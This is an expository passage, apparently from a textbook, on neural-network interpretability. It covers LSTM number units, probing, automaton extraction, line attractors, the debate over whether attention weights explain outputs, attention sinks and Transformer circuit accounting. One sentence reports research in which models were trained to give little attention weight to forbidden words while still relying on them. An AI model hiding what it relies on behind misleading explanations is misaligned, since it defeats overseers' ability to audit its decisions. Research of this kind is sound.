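In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema warn that it is hard to draw definite conclusions from individual cells and that studying them becomes less useful as networks grow. Coloring a passage by a cell's activation also can't show whether the network uses that cell.

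In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) measured one unit's contribution to classifying sentiment and then changed the unit's value. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews. A threshold on a single unit separated positive from negative film reviews with 92.30 percent accuracy, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all the units. The network generated positive reviews when the researchers held this unit at 1 and negative reviews when they held it at −1, though some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences.

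In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) traced a whole mechanism. They took an existing language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia, and tested it on subject-verb agreement. They then repeated the test with each of the 1,300 units set to zero in turn. Units 776 and 988 stood out. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with a dash where it fell by less than 10 points.

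| Sentence | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. Neither is needed when the verb directly follows its subject.

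Each unit's gates control what it stores. When the model reads "boys", the input gate of unit 776, which lets in new content, opens and the cell stores the plural. Over "near the car", the forget gate, which retains old content, stays near 1 and the input gate mostly near 0, so "car" does not overwrite the plural. Another unit, 1150, appears to control these gates. Its activity rises between the subject and the verb and drops right after the verb. Its connections to the number units' forget gates are unusually positive and those to their input gates unusually negative, which keeps the stored number in place until the verb.

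Besides the long-range number units, Lakretz and colleagues found ten units that encode the number of the most recent noun. Removing these ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten units did. When the model predicted the wrong verb, the long-range units almost always encoded the correct number, so the other ten may have outweighed them.

Researchers testing only natural sentences would have missed half of this mechanism. On a standard test set drawn from Wikipedia, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent, but removing unit 988 made little difference. The role of unit 988 became clear only in sentences built to separate singular from plural subjects.

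This kind of study assumes that a single unit carries the same information over time. That is plausible in an LSTM, because each memory cell has its own gates and can hold a value over many words. In a Transformer, no unit has to carry the plural across "near the car", because the position before the verb can attend directly to the cached entry for "boys". Some units may still respond to plural nouns, but switching one off at the words in between may not affect the verb. Researchers do study individual neurons in Transformers, and Barez and colleagues count polysemanticity, the tendency of one neuron to respond to several unrelated things, among the field's basic concepts.

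### Probing a state and then changing it

A probe can find information that the network spreads over many units. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes on the same language model that Lakretz and colleagues later analyzed. The probes used the activations at each word to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural, and they worked best on the second layer. A probe on that layer's memory cells averaged 91 percent accuracy on sentences where the model chose the right verb form, but 65 percent where it chose the wrong one.

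Next, they trained a separate probe for each word position from the subject to the verb and tested it at all the other positions. A probe trained at the subject did poorly a few words later, while probes trained on the words in between worked well at each other's positions. The model therefore represents the subject's number in one way at the subject and in another between the subject and the verb. This fits well with the two kinds of unit that Lakretz and colleagues described, although the two studies divide the state differently.

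The probes also showed when errors begin. In sentences the model got wrong, the probes were less accurate from the first two positions, before any misleading noun had appeared. Just after that noun, their accuracy fell below 50 percent. A state without information about grammatical number should give about 50 percent, so the lower figure suggests that the state contained the number of the misleading noun. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude instead that the state no longer contained the information.

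To test whether the model uses what the probes detect, the researchers paused it right after the subject. They compared the probe's prediction with the correct grammatical number, calculated how the error depended on each activation, and shifted the activations slightly in the direction that reduced the error. The model then read the rest of the sentence as usual. Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on the original test sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonsense versions with the same grammar. The probabilities of the other words hardly changed.

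The first gain is less solid than it looks, because the test set had only 41 original sentences and the model got 35 right instead of 32. The 369 nonsense sentences are better evidence, with 279 correct instead of 261. The method also needs the right answer in advance, so it can't correct a model in ordinary use. But it does show that the probes had found something that the choice of verb depends on.

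The edit works in a recurrent network because the state is all the network carries forward from earlier words. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted the hidden states and memory cells of both layers, which together make up the entire state. In a Transformer, changing the subject's vector at one layer leaves its keys and values in the lower layers unchanged, and later positions can still read them. Failing to find the subject's grammatical number at one position doesn't show that the model has lost it, since it may be stored at an earlier token's position. Probes remain a common tool for Transformers, but researchers have to choose a layer and a position for each one, as they do for patching.

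### Turning states into a finite automaton

Another approach replaces the network with a finite automaton, a simpler machine that behaves the same way. It has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. For example, four states are enough to check that a string of zeros and ones never contains three zeros in a row. Three record whether the string so far ends in no, one or two zeros, and the fourth marks strings that have already broken the rule.

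A recurrent network that accepts or rejects strings is a state machine, or automaton, though it may have infinitely many states. Giles and colleagues began extracting automata from such networks in the early 1990s. In 1996, Omlin and Giles published a method that divides the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals, treats each resulting box as one state, and records which symbols lead from box to box. With two intervals per number, a network with 8 numbers has 256 boxes, and a network with 50 numbers has about a million billion, which is far too many to explore.

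Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, start with a single box and divide it only when necessary. They use L*, a learning procedure Angluin published in 1987, which tests whether the network accepts particular strings and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the results. A second program explores this automaton and the network's boxed version side by side. If one box corresponds to two different states of the automaton, either the automaton is wrong or the box is too large. The program runs the relevant strings through the actual network to find out which, then either gives L* a counterexample or divides the box. The process repeats until the two match or time runs out.

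Weiss and colleagues tested this on networks with 100 units per layer, trained on seven simple languages that are common benchmarks. The program recovered the correct automaton for each in under two seconds. For random languages that required ten states, it found automata that agreed with the networks on at least 99.8 percent of test strings. Omlin and Giles's method did not produce a complete automaton for any of these networks within 1,000 seconds.

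Their most useful results came from networks that had learned the wrong rule. One LSTM was trained to recognize simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which have no @ sign. It never found a good automaton for this network. The one it proposed after about three minutes had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. The method therefore gives a compact description only of networks that behave like small automata, but it can expose errors in other networks too.

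Extraction requires every state to be a vector of the same length, so that a program can group states that behave alike. This doesn't work for a Transformer's cache, which grows with the text. L* could still test which strings a Transformer accepts, but the search for counterexamples would need another method, such as random sampling. Weiss and colleagues tried random sampling on two recurrent networks trained to recognize balanced parentheses. The resulting automata handled nesting only to a depth of two or three, while their own method produced automata that handled a depth of eight.

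The approach remains best suited to small recurrent networks with clear rules to learn. Barez and colleagues see a resemblance between it and current attempts to find circuits (sets of components that together carry out a task) in language models.

### Fixed points and line attractors

The update rule also makes a recurrent network a dynamical system, that is, a system whose next state follows from its current one by a fixed rule. Sussillo and Barak showed in 2013 how to study trained networks by searching for fixed points, states that the network leaves unchanged when it receives no input. A program starts from many different states h and adjusts each of them to minimize

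q = (1/N) × ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

F is the update rule, 0 is an input of zeros, N is the number of entries in h, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. If q is almost zero, h is an approximate fixed point.

Suppose a network judges reviews with a state of two numbers (a, b). At each word it keeps a and halves b. In addition, "great" adds (1, 1), "awful" adds (−1, 1), and other words add nothing. "Great food and great service" then gives these states:

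| | great | food | and | great | service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.5625 |

Every state with b = 0 is a fixed point, and these states form a line. The network's state always drifts back to this line, and its position along the line records the balance of good and bad words so far. Mathematicians call this a line attractor, a term unrelated to the attractor nouns in tests of verb agreement.

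In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues located about 500 approximate fixed points in an LSTM trained to classify Yelp reviews. The points lay along a curve. Positive words pushed the hidden state one way along it, negative words the other way, and neutral words had little effect.

To measure how long the network remembers a word, they calculated the Jacobian at each fixed point, the matrix of slopes that also appears in the vanishing-gradient problem. Its eigenvalues λ are the factors by which small displacements in particular directions shrink or grow at each step. In the invented example they are 1 for a and 0.5 for b. An eigenvalue corresponds to a memory of

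τ = |1 / ln|λ||

tokens, the time in which a displacement shrinks to about 37 percent of its size. That is about 1,000 tokens for λ = 0.999 and 1.4 tokens for λ = 0.5. In the LSTM, the slowest direction had a memory of about 1,000 tokens, the next two had about 100, and the rest had less. Since an average review has about 175 words, only a few directions can retain anything from its beginning.

The researchers found the same mechanism in four kinds of recurrent network and on three sets of reviews. It amounts to counting good and bad words regardless of order, so it can't explain why the LSTM was 95.05 percent accurate on Yelp reviews, compared with 93.37 percent for a simple classifier that counts words. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) looked for part of the explanation in an artificial task where "not" affected the next four words and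 "extremely" only the next one. Besides the line attractor, the network had directions that kept track of these two words, and activity along them faded quickly.

The linear description is also only approximate. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the Jacobian at the nearest fixed point to predict the next state, the error was about 10 percent. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linear version classified much worse than the LSTM. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) objects more generally that linear approximations hold only close to a fixed point and that researchers choose the threshold for q subjectively. The second objection seems weak here, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues got similar results with other thresholds.

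Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, describe a case in which the fixed points explain very little. A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the visible outputs. They trained recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics. Without input, each network always settled at a single fixed point, rather than having one for each hidden state of the Markov model. With noise, the network's state moved around a closed loop, staying for a while in slow regions with different output probabilities and crossing quickly between them.

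Researchers traced the crossings between regions in one 150-unit network to two groups of three units, which they call kick neurons. When they silenced these units, the network stayed in its current region, and when they doubled the units' activity, it overshot the next one. Similar interventions on unrelated units left the switching intact. The case shows a limit of searching for fixed points with the input set to zero, since a network that is reading text receives a new input at every step.

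Fixed-point analysis requires a rule that maps a state to another state of the same size, so that a program can apply it repeatedly and track the resulting states. A Transformer's cache grows with each token, so it never settles into a fixed state. The layers don't provide a single rule to repeat either, because each one normally has its own parameters.

Researchers still use the method on recurrent networks in neuroscience and text classification. Torre and colleagues work in neuroscience, where researchers train recurrent networks as models of brain activity and study their dynamics to form hypotheses about biological circuits. For text classifiers, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how the attractor's shape depends on the number of classes. It is a line for two classes, a triangle for three, and the corresponding shape in N − 1 dimensions for N classes.

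## Whether attention weights explain an output

A recurrent network's hidden state is hard to read because none of its numbers has an obvious meaning. An attention weight looks easier to read because it belongs to one pair of positions. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned this as a side benefit, writing that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". They had inspected their Transformers' attention weights and found that many heads seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence.

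Using attention weights to explain an output assumes that the weights show which words the model uses and that those words explain the output. The first assumption can fail because a weight applies to a vector, which may contain more information about neighboring words than about its own word. The second can fail because the model may use a word even though the other words would have led to the same output without it.

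### Attention and word alignment in translation

The attention grids that Bahdanau and colleagues published in 2014 suggested that attention links each translated word to its source word. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* tested this for recurrent translation models in six language directions. It compared the models' attention with word alignments from fast-align, an older program that uses large collections of translated sentences to learn which words correspond.

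| Direction | Largest weight on the word fast-align chose | Share of all weight on fast-align's words |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |

German to English is the exception. In a published example, every link is off by one position. The translations were still good, probably because each annotation covers the whole sentence, so the decoder can get the right word from a neighboring position.

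Fast-align makes mistakes too, so Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used 508 hand-aligned German-English sentence pairs. They linked each target word to the source word with the largest weight and calculated the alignment error rate, which is 0 for perfect agreement. The rate was 0.60 for one recurrent translation model, 0.37 for another whose decoder also received the result of its previous attention step, and 0.31 for GIZA++, a standard alignment program.

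The translator with the better alignments also had the higher BLEU score on these sentences, 27.18 compared with 23.85. But within that translator, better alignment didn't always mean better prediction. The mismatch between attention and the human links was almost twice as large for verbs as for nouns, yet the translator predicted verbs more accurately. To translate a verb, a model may need its subject and object, so spreading the weight over several words can help.

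A human alignment shows which words correspond, but a network didn't necessarily use those correspondences. Comparing attention weights with a human alignment tests whether the weights are a *plausible* explanation, meaning one that makes sense to a person. A *faithful* explanation accurately describes how the model arrived at its output. The German-to-English weights are implausible as word links, but they still record exactly how the decoder mixed the annotations.

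### Different weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights are faithful explanations of a model's output. Its main model reads a text with a bidirectional LSTM, averages the states h_1, …, h_T using attention weights, and computes a prediction from the average. Most of the later debate was about similar classifiers with a single attention layer.

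If attention weights show how much each word matters, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention weight with rankings by two other measures, gradient and deletion. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Deletion measures how much the prediction changes when a word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

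| Task | LSTM: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and deletion | Word-by-word encoder: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Online posts, hockey or baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records, type of anemia | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

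(For the first three tasks, the table gives one of the two classes.)

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient rank about 69 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. The last column is for a simpler model that computes each vector from one word alone, so a weight on a position is a weight on that word. Agreement is much higher for this model. This suggests that the mismatch comes mainly from the LSTM, which mixes information from different words before the attention layer averages the vectors.

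Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction, which was often tiny even when one word had a large weight before shuffling. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlight "waste", as in "what a waste of time". With alternative weights that highlight "was" instead, the model still gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive.

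It is easy to see how this can happen in a classifier with two classes. The model multiplies the averaged state by a learned vector θ to get a single score, so

θ · (α_1 h_1 + … + α_T h_T) = α_1 (θ · h_1) + … + α_T (θ · h_T)

Each position has its own score θ · h_t, and the model takes an average of these scores, weighted by attention. Suppose the LSTM has spread a review's negative sentiment across all its positions, so that three of them have scores of −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Each score corresponds to a probability of about 0.01, and so does any weighted average of them, whatever the weights are. In such a case the weights do not explain the prediction, because the LSTM had already determined it before the attention layer.

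Moving attention weight away from a few words did change the prediction when those words were strong evidence, as in hospital records of patients with diabetes. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients and deletion aren't a ground truth, and that a long tail of irrelevant words may lower τ. But those words should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion, which generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

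### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights rank the states by importance, a lower standard that ignores how the states relate to the original words. They set a state's weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's choice among five or ten classes changed.

Removing the state with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, so the weights are somewhat informative. But removing it left the decision unchanged in at least 85 percent of cases, even though these models mostly assigned weights to ten or fewer sentences.

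Serrano and Smith next removed states in ranked order, starting from the top, until the model's decision changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by gradient, here the rate at which the model's confidence changes with each weight. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without such mixing, attention weights did about as well as gradients, and decisions changed after far fewer removals.

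This agrees with the word-by-word results of Jain and Wallace. Attention weights are most informative when each vector still represents its own word, but a model that keeps its vectors that way is somewhat less accurate. Among classifiers with one attention layer over all the words, those without mixing scored 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points lower than those with a recurrent encoder.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

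In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to the experiments with alternative weights. The part of the model that computes the weights is trained together with the rest. Jain and Wallace bypassed it and chose new weights separately for each text, which leaves so much freedom that finding weights that give the same result is unsurprising. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, whose scores can combine into the same result in many ways. The existence of another set of weights also doesn't make the original explanation wrong, unless an explanation has to be the only one possible.

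Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own for LSTM classifiers. The simplest gives every position the same attention weight. If the model does equally well, it didn't need its learned weights. On two news tasks, it did nearly as well, so they dropped those tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

To measure ordinary variation, "Attention Is Not Not Explanation" compares the attention weights from eight training runs of the same model, each with different random starting parameters. The weights were similar across runs on single sentences from film reviews but varied a lot on records of patients without diabetes. Finding a different set of weights for those records therefore isn't strong evidence that attention fails to explain the output.

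The remaining two tests use a second model. In one, a simple network processes each word without seeing its neighbors and combines the results using weights from elsewhere, including those of the trained LSTM. In the other, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete LSTM to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights. For each text it minimizes

L = D(prediction) − λ × KL(weights)

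where D is the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how much the second goal counts. They then gave the imitator's weights to the word-by-word network too. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
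|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, weights of the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, weights of an imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

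The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself, so the LSTM's weights can't be arbitrary. The imitator's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. They worked well on the anemia task, probably because a few words decide those cases, which kept the imitator's weights closer to the original.

The best imitator models still matched the original model's F1 on all four tasks, with average differences in predicted probability of only 0.014 to 0.036. Their attention weights clearly differed from the original's, though less extremely than those Jain and Wallace had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that this should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a decision.

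The result with the simple network shows that the LSTM's weights pick out words that are useful for the task, which is a reason to find them plausible. It doesn't show that the LSTM's own decision depended on those words, as faithfulness requires. The imitators show only that a model with a misleading attention map can exist. An ordinary model has no training goal that pushes its weights away from the words it uses. Misleading maps are a greater concern when someone wants to hide what a model relies on. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, cite a 2020 paper by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little weight on forbidden words while still relying on them.

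Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different things by "explanation". Jain and Wallace asked whether attention shows why a model made a prediction, and for recurrent classifiers it mostly doesn't. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that different attention weights can produce the same prediction, but argue that attention can still provide a plausible explanation. Plausible explanations have their uses, but they don't help much in finding out whether a model is right for the wrong reasons.

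### Whether classifiers were a fair test

A text classifier may be an unfair test, because it hardly depends on attention. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) compared learned weights with equal weights on three tasks. Equal weights made little difference in classification, but Bastings and Filippova note that they make a translation model substantially worse. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train imitators for question answering and for inference between sentences, but the method failed to produce different weights, perhaps because weights are harder to replace when the model depends on them.

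A model can need attention to predict well and still have weights that don't faithfully explain its output. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the earlier tests on hospital notes averaging about 2,600 to 3,900 tokens. Attention helped a great deal on these notes. With attention, the LSTM's probability of ranking a patient who died within a year above one who survived rose from 0.74 to 0.83. The weights still agreed only modestly with gradients, with an average τ between 0.24 and 0.49, and very different weights often gave the same prediction. Replacing the learned weights with ones from a simple word-counting model lowered the ranking probability only to 0.80.

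Bastings and Filippova instead recommend saliency methods for finding which input words mattered most. One of these multiplies each word's input vector by the gradient of the output with respect to it. This takes into account the whole calculation from input to output, while an attention weight describes a single step. The case is strong for that purpose, but saliency methods have their own problems. Some work by deleting words, which can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and scores for individual words don't show how the words combine. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), a survey that now covers papers up to 2025, still treats the question of whether attention explains an output as a debate.

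### Weights, value vectors and the residual connection

The classifiers in the debate had one attention layer, or two at most. The original Transformer has eight heads in each of 18 attention steps, so every translation produces 144 grids of attention weights. Someone who looks through all of them is likely to find one that fits a plausible explanation. Each grid also describes less of the calculation than a recurrent classifier's single grid does.

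One reason is that a head averages value vectors, and these differ in length. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value vector | (0.1, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Length of the value vector | 0.1 | 5 |
| Weighted value vector | (0.09, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Length of the weighted vector | 0.09 | 0.5 |

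Token A has nine times the attention weight of token B, but B contributes more than five times as much to the head's output of (0.39, 0.40). *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring ‖α f(x)‖, the length of the weighted vector, rather than the attention weight α alone. The vector f(x) is the value vector multiplied by the layer's output matrix, a step the example leaves out.

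The length of a token's weighted vector is a better measure of its importance than its attention weight, but length ignores direction. Two tokens with weighted vectors of (2, 0) and (−2, 0) both look important by length, but their vectors sum to zero. A long vector can also point in a direction that no later layer uses.

Attention weights leave out even more because of the residual connection, which adds the head's output to the vector already at this position. If that vector was (6, 8) before the attention step, with a length of 10, it is (6.39, 8.40) afterward. The head has added a vector only about a twentieth as long as the one already there. The grid shows where the addition came from but has no entry for the existing vector. The feed-forward network then changes the vector again, and no attention weight records that change either.

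Mixing also accumulates across layers, so from the second layer on, a weight on "river" also covers information from other words. Jain and Wallace found this problem with the LSTM, and in the Transformer it recurs at each of these layers.

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a correction in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), which they called attention rollout. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix of weights A and assumes that half of each new vector comes from attention and half from the residual connection:

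Ã = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and represents the part of each vector that stays at its own position. Multiplying the matrices Ã of all layers up to a given layer estimates how much each input token contributes at that layer.

If two layers both have the masked weights from the earlier example, "the river bank", then in each layer the weights for "bank" are 0.023 on "the", 0.786 on "river" and 0.191 on "bank" itself. Halving these weights and adding 0.5 to the last one gives 0.012, 0.393 and 0.596. After the second layer, the estimated shares are 0.057 for "the", 0.589 for "river" and 0.355 for "bank". The share of "the" is more than twice its raw weight because some of it comes through "river".

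Rollout accounts for the mixing but leaves the other problems unsolved. It still ignores the lengths of the value vectors and everything the feed-forward networks do. It also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, although the attention step's share in the example with (6, 8) was far from half.

### What individual heads do

Vaswani and colleagues had also claimed that different heads learn different tasks, and later work supported this. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues studied BERT, an encoder-only Transformer from Google. Although BERT had not been trained to parse sentences, they found one head in which an article's largest attention weight usually fell on its noun, and another in which a direct object's usually fell on its verb.

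In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues examined how much such heads matter. In a translation encoder, they identified heads that focus on neighboring positions, heads that follow grammatical relations, and a head that focuses on rare words. They then trained the model further with a penalty that pushed it to switch heads off. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15, and the heads with recognizable roles tended to be removed last.

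So some heads do have real roles, but most of the grids from that encoder belonged to heads it could work without. Raganato and colleagues' translators with fixed attention patterns support this conclusion. Both results come from models that were trained after the change and could adapt to it. They show that a translator can learn to work without most heads, but they don't show that the original model made no use of them.

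### Attention sinks

In many Transformers, the largest weights fall on tokens that carry almost no information. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (2019) gives an example in which a translation Transformer's average attention falls mainly on the punctuation mark at the end of a German sentence. Clark and colleagues found a similar concentration in BERT on the special token that separates sentences, and changing the weight on that token had little effect on the output. Xiao, Tian and colleagues reported in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) that decoder-only models put heavy weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. The term "attention sink" comes from that paper.

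A simple explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so the head can't give every position a weight of zero when it has nothing useful to add. It can get nearly the same effect by putting most of the weight on a token with a tiny value vector, like token A above. In a decoder, the first token is convenient for this because it is the only one that every position can attend to.

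A sink can be important even though it contains no information. If we delete token A in the example and the softmax rescales the remaining weight, token B's weight rises from 0.1 to 1, and the head's output jumps from (0.39, 0.40) to (3, 4). In practice, when Xiao and colleagues saved memory by dropping the oldest entries from the key-value cache, the models failed as soon as the first tokens were gone. Keeping just four of them solved the problem. A removal test like Serrano and Smith's would rank token A as the most important. That ranking is correct because A controls how much the head adds, but it is misleading for anyone who wants to know where the content came from.

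Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found the same kind of control in translation. When the decoder attends mostly to an uninformative source token, its next word depends less on the source sentence and more on the translation so far. They conclude that the weights are poor word alignments but a good guide to the model's predictions. In their account, a large weight on a full stop means the source contributes little at that step. Treating the weight as a link between two words, or as noise, would miss this.

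Two papers from 2025 support the idea that sinks let a head do very little. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that sinks limit how much information mixes between positions, since too much mixing over many layers would make the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues added a gate that can scale each head's output down toward zero, and the sinks largely disappeared. The second result is better evidence for why sinks arise, because the gate removed the supposed need for them.

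### Uses of an attention map

Attention maps are still useful for some purposes. Small weights are often more informative than large ones because they can rule out a direct route for information. If a head gives a position a weight of 0.001 and the value vector there has ordinary length, almost nothing passes directly from that position through that head. If the position is masked, its weight is exactly zero and nothing passes directly. The information may still arrive through another head or by way of another token.

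An attention map can also help people without being faithful. Bastings and Filippova mention an experiment in which highlighted words from a model trained to match human judgments helped people finish a task faster. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model used those words to reach its answer.

Attention maps are an easy source of hypotheses about how a model works. If a head regularly attends to the previous token, or to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, it is worth testing by ablation or activation patching. Researchers found the induction head, one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models, partly by noticing such a pattern.

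## Tracing circuits through a Transformer

An attention map shows which positions a head attends to, but not what the head takes from them or how this changes the output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed how to calculate all three from the weights of small Transformers. It extended an approach developed for image recognition networks to language models. The aim is to find the circuit that produces a given behavior.

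### The residual stream as a sum

After the last layer, the residual stream at each position is the token's vector plus everything the layers have added to it:

x_final = x_0 + outputs of all heads + outputs of all feed-forward networks

The model multiplies x_final by an unembedding matrix W_U, which gives one number, called a logit, for each word in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, so each head adds its own amount to each logit. If a head adds 2 to the logit of "Rome" and nothing to that of "Paris", it multiplies the ratio of Rome's probability to Paris's by about 7.4, whatever the other components add.

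This gave analysts a new unit of study, the vector that one component adds to the stream. In an LSTM they could study a single number, such as the cell that stores a plural, because each cell has its own gates. The individual numbers in a residual stream have no such role, because rotating all the vectors and adjusting the matrices that read and write them would change every number without changing the model's behavior.

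Each component reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. An analyst can multiply an earlier component's output matrix by a later component's input matrix to measure how much the later one reads of what the earlier one wrote, even with many layers between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. The stream is crowded and hard to read directly. A feed-forward network typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has numbers, so after 25 layers, 100 times as many units have written to the stream as it has numbers to hold their outputs.

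### What one token adds at another position

Multiplying the joined outputs of all the heads by one matrix is equivalent to giving each head its own block W_O of that matrix and adding the results. With vectors written as columns, so that matrices stand on the left, a head's output at position t is

W_O × (α_t1 W_V x_1 + α_t2 W_V x_2 + …) = α_t1 W_O W_V x_1 + α_t2 W_O W_V x_2 + …

The source token at position s therefore adds α_ts W_O W_V x_s to position t. In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward network, the next step is the unembedding, so the token's direct effect on the logits is

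α_ts W_U W_O W_V x_s

In the earlier example of "the river bank", the head at "bank" had weights of 0.023, 0.786 and 0.191. Suppose W_O leaves vectors unchanged and there are two possible next words, "lends" and "floods", whose logits are the first and second numbers in the stream.

| Source | Added to the stream at "bank" | Logit of "lends" | Logit of "floods" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank", through the residual connection | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
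| "the", through the head | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 | 0 |
| "river", through the head | (0, 1.57) | 0 | 1.57 |
| "bank", through the head | (0.38, 0.19) | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Total | (1.43, 2.76) | 1.43 | 2.76 |

"Floods" leads by 1.33, which makes it 3.8 times as probable as "lends". Without the contribution of "river", "lends" would be slightly ahead.

This kind of accounting doesn't work for an ordinary recurrent network. In a 40-word text, the first word affects the last state only through 39 later nonlinear updates, and a nonlinear function of a sum does not split into one part per term. With squaring, (2 + 3)² is 25 but 2² + 3² is 13, and the remaining 12 is the cross term 2 × 2 × 3, which depends on both numbers. An analyst can multiply the Jacobians of all 39 steps to estimate the effect of a small change to the first word's vector. But these Jacobians depend on the other words, and the estimate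 can be far off for a large change, such as replacing the word.

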